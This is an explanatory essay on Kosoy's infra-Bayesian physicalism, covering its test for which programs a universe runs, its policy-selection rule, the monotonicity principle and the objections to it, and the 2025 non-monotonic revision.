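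The test also distinguishes Chalmers's two machines that always print 0. Suppose both machines are given a large number that nobody has tested for primality. The real prime tester's memory would end up in a different state if the number were prime, but the strip of paper would carry the same marks either way.

An exact copy of the agent passes the test because it runs the same program as the agent. That program has one output in each assignment, so changing the output changes what both machines do. A copy that uses low voltage for 1 also passes, because the test depends only on whether the physical states would differ, not on how they represent the output. MacAskill's foreign calculator passes for the same reason, whatever its minus sign means.

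Because the test is indifferent to representation, it implies that a tray holding eggs in a 7 by 9 grid computes 7 × 9, though the tray has no inner states and goes through no steps. The test also can't distinguish two algorithms that the agent knows to have the same output. If the tape depends on the output of one, it depends on the output of the other, so under this test a universe that adds by counting also adds in columns, and vice versa. And since the test applies to a whole universe, it can show that a program runs somewhere but not which object runs it. To ask about a single predictor, we would have to let Φ describe only that predictor.

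### How the agent finds itself and chooses

The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent imagines two cases, one in which its program outputs "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input, and one in which it outputs "raise the right hand". If the universe described by the hypothesis would look different in the two cases, that universe is running the agent's program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room.

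The number of copies makes no difference, because Kosoy thinks there is no such number. On her view, a universe either runs you on a given history or it doesn't. Two servers in different rooms might seem to run two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires.

The agent considers each of its possible policies, which assign an action to every history. For each policy, it finds the worst expected loss among the distributions in which its program follows that policy. It then adopts the policy for which this loss is lowest. It should therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because both machines cooperate in every distribution in which its program outputs "cooperate". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes such agents as using functional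 decision theory.

The agent must not be certain of its own choice in advance. If its beliefs ruled out an action, they would leave no weight for calculating that action's expected loss, so the loss would come to 0 and the action would look perfect. Slepnev's proof-searching agent has a similar problem with actions it can prove it won't take.

Kosoy adds a restriction on what the agent controls. Somebody could simulate the agent waking up with false memories, and if it had to take responsibility for what it does in such a simulation, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn anything for certain. It therefore treats the simulation's behaviour as outside its control unless the universe has also run its program on every earlier stage of the remembered history. This restricted claim is narrower than the claim that agents control their algorithm's output wherever it runs.

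The losses depend on which programs run and what they output, not directly on physical states. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own code with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. An agent that wants paperclips has to value computations that simulate a world with paperclips, and it can't prefer real paperclips to simulated ones.

The agent must start with its own source code, as Dai's does, because the bridge transform doesn't identify which program the agent is. People don't have their source code, but Kosoy doesn't see this as an obstacle. She thinks a person can follow the theory as a procedure, and the procedure can refer to its own code even if the person's brain can't. That gives the person a definite program to look for, but a predictor may have modelled the person's brain instead of the procedure.

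### Where the link between mathematics and physics comes from

Kosoy's test starts from an agent's joint belief about program outputs and possible histories of the universe. If the agent believes that a rock's state would have been different had a chess program output another move, the rock passes the test for running that program. An agent that sees no link between mathematics and physics can never be sure that any program is running. When Filan asked whether the two should be linked in the agent's prior beliefs, Kosoy answered that otherwise the theory is "just not going to work".

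Kosoy doesn't want a programmer to specify the links by hand. The agent should start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses of every kind, including some with no links, and use evidence to narrow them down. This seems reasonable for calculators. Someone who has watched a calculator get a thousand sums right has good reason to expect it to get the next one right, even without knowing the answer. The approach may also deal with the rock, since a hypothesis that ties the rock to a chess program would need something like the waterfall's enormous table, so a simplicity prior would give that hypothesis very little weight.

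Kosoy's test is less helpful when two equally simple hypotheses fit all the same evidence and disagree only about what would have happened if a function had given another output. FDT's critics complain about these cases. Kosoy's agent can have a definite belief about them, but that belief comes from its prior.

What the agent knows also affects which programs count as running. Once it is certain that a program outputs 1, no history can leave 0 as a possible output, so the program counts as running even in the universe with the constant tape. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes the matter subjective. They suggest it may not, because an agent that has learned a mathematical fact is itself part of the universe, and its memory now depends on that fact. This is a fair reply if the physical history includes the agent, but it doesn't explain why a belief should affect whether a program counts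 as running in a universe where nobody has that belief.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* raises the more technical doubt that using every possible rule *s* in the definition "doesn't feel fully principled". Kosoy had told Filan that she thought she could prove that the bridge transform reproduces the normal predictions of quantum mechanics, with a single universe and, in ordinary circumstances, a single copy of everyone. The paper tests the theory on a toy model and finds counterexamples to exact agreement with those predictions. In some of them, the universe runs the agent on two incompatible histories. A weaker result does hold. If quantum mechanics makes an observation very unlikely, the agent can be nearly certain that it isn't there to make it, in the sense that the highest probability of its absence is close to 1.

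### More programs can never be worse

The best-known objection is that the theory limits what such an agent can want. In the original version, the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. Whether it describes the universe in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, a finer description could always reveal further programs. Since it judges options by the worst case, it assumes that any program it would hate to see running may already be running, so trying to prevent that program would achieve nothing.

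The result is that running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The agent can't welcome running a happy person but object to running someone who wishes he didn't exist. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome. Two agents with exactly opposed preferences can't both obey the principle unless neither cares which programs run, so it rules out some ordinary contests. Kosoy described it to Filan as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

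*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* gives an example of how bad this could be. An agent can accept a trade in which it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes that the insides of quarks, which it has never observed, already contain vast numbers of identical people being tortured in the same way. If the harm to identical copies doesn't add up, torturing one more makes hardly any difference. The agent doesn't assume that quarks also contain children getting ice creams, because that would be good, so it accepts the trade.

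The post concludes that, given that assumption about copies, worst-case reasoning is at fault. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty also allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Her theory allows for this because she suspects that agents need it to learn as their descriptions of the world become finer. About a year after publishing the theory, she called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange. The theory was still her best guess.

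### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, replaces the original formula with a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, the transform keeps only the distributions in which the physical history leaves as much open as the two conditions allow, then restores what consistency requires. A program now counts as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must run. On the constant tape, only triples with both outputs open remain, so the agent concludes that the program is not running. The agent can then prefer that a program not run, so the monotonicity principle no longer applies. An agent that sees no link between the rock and a program can also now deny that the rock runs it.

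Learning more should only narrow down the possibilities, as it did in the original, but under the revision it can introduce one that the agent had excluded. For example, the agent with the constant tape is certain that the program is not running. If it then learns from pure mathematics that the program outputs 1, it becomes certain that the program is running, although the tape hasn't changed.

Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle contains some truth about learning, because an agent can discover that a program is running but can't become confident that one isn't. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap. Without one, nobody has shown that such an agent would learn which programs its universe runs. Kosoy has sketched an approach in which the agent learns mathematics by running programs on a simulator before it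 acts in the world.

She has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism". The old name was misleading, since on her view a theory of physics means nothing until someone combines it with beliefs about what programs output.
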